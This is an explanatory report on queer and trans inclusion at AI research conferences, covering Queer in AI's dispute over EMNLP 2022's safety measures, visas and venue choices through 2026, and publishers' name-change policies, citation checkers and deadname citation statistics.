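According to Ovalle and colleagues, EMNLP also asked Queer in AI to approve its safety measures. They call the request predatory, meaning that the conference included the group for its own benefit. They say the group refused partly because it was unwilling to speak for all queer people. The other reason was that the conference operated in a different "domain of power" for trans people, presumably because it couldn't control the laws and border officials they would face.

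Both reasons are strong. An endorsement would have let the organizers answer critics by pointing to Queer in AI, while attendees would have carried the risk if the assurances proved wrong. A long-term resident with an academic job is a good source on daily life, but a trans visitor can learn little about passport control from his experience. He also pointed to Abu Dhabi's low crime rate, which has no bearing on what the police might do.

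The conference also has a reasonable defence. It couldn't change the country's laws, and it published specific warnings rather than just general reassurance. Asking a queer organization to review those plans was sensible. Queer in AI could perhaps have criticized the measures without approving them, and the case study doesn't record whether it offered to. Only Queer in AI has given a public account of the request, so it is hard to judge without the correspondence whether "predatory" is a fair description.

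Queer in AI held events at EMNLP in 2020 and 2021, but its records list none for 2022. *Affinity group round up from NeurIPS 2022* (Daly, 2022) mentions a LatinX in AI social at EMNLP but none by Queer in AI. The group may have stayed away in protest, or its volunteers may not have wanted to travel there.

### Visas and locations up to 2026

A location can also exclude people who can't get a visa. For its workshop at NAACL 2022 in Seattle, Queer in AI set a submission deadline of 10 April for authors who would need a visa and 20 May for everyone else. It accepted papers on a rolling basis. Authors who met the first deadline had up to 13 weeks before the conference, compared with about seven weeks for the later one. The organizers promised to help with visas as best they could but made no guarantees.

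EACL 2026 sent acceptance notices for main conference papers on 3 January, about eleven weeks before the meeting. The diversity chairs told authors to apply for visas immediately, without waiting to hear about a grant. The advice was practical, but it meant that people had to start paying for a trip they might not be able to afford.

The safest place for a conference may not be the easiest to enter. Baez Santamaría and colleagues praised Rabat as the first African location for an ACL conference, and reported that it drew more African participants than any other ACL chapter's meeting. But Morocco criminalizes same-sex acts. The chairs' report doesn't discuss queer attendees' safety, and EACL's *Transportation/Travel* page covers only trains, taxis and similar matters. EMNLP gave visitors more useful information about this in 2022. A rule against meeting in countries with such laws would have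 excluded Rabat and many other places that African researchers can reach more easily than Europe or America.

Arase (2026) announced in *2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* that EMNLP 2026 would take place in Budapest from 24 to 29 October. According to misterb&b, a company that sells accommodation to gay travellers, the Hungarian government banned Pride events in 2025 and removed legal protections for gender identity. The company nevertheless describes central Budapest as welcoming. Neither Queer in AI nor Weber seems to have commented publicly on the choice of city, so there is no basis for assuming a dispute like the one over Abu Dhabi.

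Travel to the United States has also become a worry. The Associated Press reported in *Global LGBTQ+ advocates gather 'on Trump's doorstep' at World Pride* (2025) that foreign visitors were anxious about traveling to Washington for the event in June 2025. That December, the mathematician John Baez (2025) wrote in *conferences in the US*, an online discussion among researchers in another field, that a US plan to ask visitors for five years of social media history could be a reason to hold conferences elsewhere. Such a rule could be especially risky for queer researchers who are open online but not at home or at work.

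ACL still chose San Diego for July 2026, according to Computational Linguistics' *2026 \*ACL Conference Dates* (2025). NeurIPS (2025) used two sites, San Diego and Mexico City. The Mexico City site may have helped people who couldn't or didn't want to enter the United States, but the conference's main page doesn't explain the choice, and no available source credits it to Queer in AI or Weber.

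## Changing an author's name on published papers

A published paper can keep an author's former name in circulation for decades. It can out a trans woman to anyone who looks it up, and it usually lists her employer, which helps a hostile reader find her. For *Making a Name for Myself* (2026), Pranav, Gautam and colleagues interviewed 11 researchers about names in publishing. Two of them described cases of violence against trans researchers who had been outed through academic records.

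Distancing herself from the old papers also has a drawback, because a search for her current name misses them and her publication record looks shorter than it is. In the same study's survey, 11 of the 36 respondents said that changing names had split their citation counts.

### One correction, step by step

Suppose Maya, the invented attendee whose passport has her former name, published a paper at an ACL conference in 2018, before her transition. She now wants her current name on it.

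The paper is in the ACL Anthology, where each paper's page has a "Fix data" button for correcting the listing. *Requesting Corrections* (2025) explains that the staff treat the PDF as authoritative and generally accept a change to the listing only if it matches the PDF, so Maya needs a new PDF first. She should also avoid the button, because it files a request on GitHub, where anyone could see both names. The Anthology accepts sensitive requests by email and usually processes them in monthly batches. Two researchers told Pranav and colleagues that their changes took two weeks.

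Under the Anthology's general rules, the original PDF stays online beside any revision, with a short public summary of the changes. This suits a corrected footnote, but it would keep Maya's former name public. ACL has a separate policy for name changes, and Pranav and colleagues say the Anthology handles them discreetly. However, the staff can't currently regenerate full volumes, the files that contain all of a conference's papers, so her former name may still appear there.

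Maya's older paper may also be listed on a different author page from her later ones. *New Author System in the ACL Anthology* (2026) lists name changes as one reason it is hard to match papers to people. Staff can merge the two pages, but that alone doesn't remove the former name from the paper. According to *Names in the ACL Anthology* (2026), the Anthology now encourages authors to register an ORCID iD, an identifier that stays the same when a name changes.

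The correction then has to reach places that ACL doesn't control. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, handles name changes comparatively well because it works with ORCID. Clarivate, which runs the citation database Web of Science, builds its author records from the names on publications, so the publisher has to act first. On Google Scholar, Maya can edit her own profile but not her co-authors' versions of the listing. Papers that have already cited her still contain her former name, and anyone who copies those references repeats it.

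Recorded talks are harder to fix than papers because they may include an author's old name, voice and appearance. Ovalle and colleagues want publishers to add a disclaimer to recordings they can't edit, if the author wishes. They also say Queer in AI worked with ACL on handling requests to keep videos private. In November 2021, ACL asked a committee to consider a process for these requests. Its December 2023 resolution approving a name-change policy doesn't mention videos, so it's unclear whether authors have a formal right to withdraw them from public view.

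### What a publisher has to decide

Publishers differ on whether to ask for proof. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher of computing research, adopted a policy in November 2019 that requires a "verified request" but doesn't define the term (ACM, 2019). One advocate told Pranav and colleagues that an early proposal would have had ACM collect and keep copies of documents such as driver's licences. De Gruyter Brill's *Author Name Change Policy* requires no official proof. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, doesn't require it either, according to Physics World's *Scientific journal publishers announce trans inclusive name change policies*.

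It seems better for publishers not to require legal proof of a name change. They need to check that the request comes from the author, since a stranger could otherwise rename someone maliciously, but they can do that through the author's account or a known email address. A driver's licence shows that a government has recognized the new name. That recognition can be expensive or impossible to get, and it has no bearing on who wrote the paper.

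Journals normally announce corrections so that readers can see what changed and databases can update their records. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, acknowledges in *Author name changes working group* that notices of name changes can harm trans authors by disclosing their gender identity and keeping their former names in circulation.

ACM puts a corrected version online and keeps the original out of public view, releasing it only for good cause, such as a subpoena. This largely answers the objection that silent changes falsify the historical record, because the original still exists and the findings haven't changed. Authors who want readers to connect their old and new names, perhaps after marrying, can ask ACM to link them. The American Mathematical Society also lets authors choose whether to have a notice of the change, and tells co-authors only with the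 author's permission, according to its *Author Name Changes*.

References in other people's papers are the hardest to correct. ACM may correct them if the citing paper's contact author agrees. For a widely cited researcher, that could mean hundreds of separate requests, and ACM has no control over other publishers. It is much easier to catch a former name while the citing authors are still preparing their final files for publication.

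### Who got the policies changed

A founder of a working group on name changes recalls in Social Science Space's *Publishers* (2021) that no major publisher had a formal policy in 2019. According to Science Editor (2021), ACM was the first major publisher to issue one publicly, and the researcher Theresa Jean Tanenbaum drafted it.

ACM's name-change policy followed a bitter dispute. Interviewees told Pranav and colleagues that an earlier effort at ACM in 2017–18 collapsed after a senior member harassed the person leading it. In September 2019, new advocates wrote a proposal over a weekend. ACM rejected it completely before agreeing to a compromise. The interviewees remember that authors needed signed letters from their co-authors. The policy on ACM's website doesn't mention these letters, so ACM may have required them in practice.

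The table shows what followed at ACL and at two services that AI researchers use heavily. arXiv hosts preprints, which are papers that authors post before formal publication, and OpenReview manages peer review for many conferences.

| Date | Organization | Step |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | ACM | Lets authors replace a former name on published papers |
| March 2021 | arXiv | Posts an update on its name-change policy |
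| March 2021 | ACL | Lets authors correct names on preprints at any time, even when anonymity rules apply |
| 2021 | NAACL | Offers to search final papers for an author's former name |
| November 2021 | ACL | Plans a committee on name changes, citations and videos |
| 2022 | OpenReview | Responds to a public complaint about its name and email rules |
| December 2023 | ACL | Approves its Name Change Policy |
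| September 2025 | ACL | Approves authorship rules that allow name changes at every stage, including after the final-paper deadline |

The dates for arXiv and OpenReview come from the references in Ovalle and colleagues. Pranav and colleagues date arXiv's policy to 2023 and NAACL's procedure to 2022, without explaining the difference.

The campaign at ACM grew into the Name Change Policy Working Group, which negotiates with publishers across academia. Its advocates promoted five principles, set out in COPE's *High level principles for name changes in publishing*. Under these principles, a change should be easy to request, cover every record, attract no attention, happen quickly and stay in place. Pranav and colleagues, some of whom belong to the working group or have worked with it, credit it with persuading every major publisher to adopt a policy.

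Queer in AI worked alongside this group, mainly on AI conferences. No available source shows that it helped draft ACM's policy. NAACL, however, thanked Queer in AI, the working group and Jasmijn Bastings for their advocacy and advice, and cited Queer in AI's survey of people who had changed their names. Respondents gave an average score of 2.8 out of five when asked whether the venues they published in had inclusive name-change policies.

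Under the NAACL procedure, an author who had changed their name emailed the former name to the publication chairs, who searched the final papers for it and asked the citing authors to correct their references. This meant disclosing the name the author wanted people to forget, and the chairs couldn't guarantee that the citing authors would comply. NAACL called the procedure a stopgap. A Pranav, who was first author on Queer in AI's conference guide, wrote it with Ryan Cotterell on behalf of NAACL's diversity and publication chairs.

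No available source shows that Weber worked on any of these policies. Weber reportedly served as a social chair at the same NAACL conference and co-wrote the guide, which the procedure recommends. Neither fact shows that they worked on the procedure.

Ovalle and colleagues also say, somewhat generously, that most AI-related venues now have name-change policies and procedures. In January 2026, Pranav and colleagues found no available policy at AAAI, ICLR or ICML, three of the largest AI conferences. The earlier paper's only citation for ICML's publisher is a 2021 comment on a request to fix an author's name. A publisher may well help people who ask, but authors who can't find a policy may not know they can ask.

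### The citation checker

Queer in AI built a program that checks citations without requiring anyone to disclose a former name, which was the main problem with the NAACL procedure. It reads the reference list in a paper's PDF and searches the ACL Anthology, DBLP and arXiv for each title. If it finds a close match with a different author list, it prompts a correction. For example, if a colleague cites Maya's 2018 paper from an old bibliography file, the program flags the difference because the Anthology now lists her current name. It can also catch missing co-authors.

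By 2023, ACL had built the checker into its system for preparing final papers, according to Ovalle and colleagues. It's unclear whether ACL still uses it in 2026. That June, Pranav and colleagues released a newer open-source checker and urged every publisher to adopt automatic checks, but they didn't report whether the older tool was still in use.

The checker can miss books and journal articles that aren't in its three databases, as well as references whose titles it can't read correctly. It also depends on the databases being right. If Maya hasn't yet corrected her 2018 paper, the checker will accept her former name and could prompt a colleague who used her current name to change it back.

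False alarms and trivial differences are another problem. Of the 2,738 genuine discrepancies that annotators examined for the 2026 study, only about 41 (1.5%) were deadnames. Three-quarters involved compound names, typing errors or nicknames. Fixing these helps researchers with Spanish or Arabic names, whose surnames others often cut short, but an author who gets dozens of warnings about "Rob" and "Robert" may stop reading them.

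### Fewer deadnames, for uncertain reasons

Pranav and colleagues analysed 106,410 papers from major AI conferences. They estimate that deadname citations fell from 25.3 per 1,000 papers in 2019 to 5.3 in 2021 and 1.9 in 2024, then rose to 2.5 in 2025. They attribute the fall to new policies, citation checks and Queer in AI's advocacy.

The timing fits only partly, because the rate had already dropped to 14.7 in 2020, before NAACL or ACL acted, and most of the decline came before ACL approved its policy in 2023. Authors correcting their own records may have contributed.

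The measurement is also rough. To protect privacy, annotators didn't look anyone up. They mainly counted cases where the surname and first initial matched but the first name differed. Many trans researchers keep their initials, but this method misses those who don't and may include ordinary mistakes. With only about 41 deadnames in the whole sample, the rise in 2025 could come from very few citations.

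The same study found 899 naming errors of all kinds per 1,000 papers at conferences with visible, accessible policies, compared with 996 elsewhere. This is weak evidence that policies reduce errors, because the study counts ACL's conferences and NeurIPS as having policies even in the years before they adopted them. Per 1,000 citations, the rates are 17.1 and 18.1, a difference the authors acknowledge is negligible in practice.

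### Where former names survive

Some publishers take far longer than the Anthology. Four researchers reported waits of six to nine months at ACM, and one waited more than two years at the journal PLOS One. ACM at first handled requests one person at a time, with part-time contractors editing each PDF, so when one senior scholar's papers took six or seven months, everyone behind them in the queue had to wait. Only four of the 36 survey respondents said publishers had removed their former name completely. The respondents were also self-selected, but the individual delays are still serious.

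Google Scholar has been the most persistent problem. In 2021, Robyn Speer published two complaints, one accusing it of deadnaming trans authors and obstructing their name changes. Queer in AI publicly called on Google to fix the problem in 2022, and Pranav and colleagues say the company never responded. By then the group had given up Google's sponsorship, so it couldn't threaten to refuse the money.

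Researchers interviewed in late 2025 said Google Scholar still had no name-change policy and nobody they could email. Thirteen survey respondents had spent more than a year trying to correct their names there. Google Scholar was also the main source of citations for 22 of the 36 respondents, so its errors easily end up in new papers. It indexes millions of papers automatically and can't review each one by hand, but it could let a verified author correct a name across all versions of a paper.

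Old reference lists can spread an author's former name even after the publisher has corrected it. Of 22 respondents who tracked their citations, 18 still found their former names in recent papers. Five of the 36 said they mainly reuse existing bibliographies without checking them. One professor noticed deadnames increasing again after years of improvement, and blamed researchers who use language models to write references. A model trained mostly on older papers could repeat an old name, though one that looks up the current record might avoid the mistake. The professor relies on colleagues to watch for her former name when they review papers and ask the authors to correct it.
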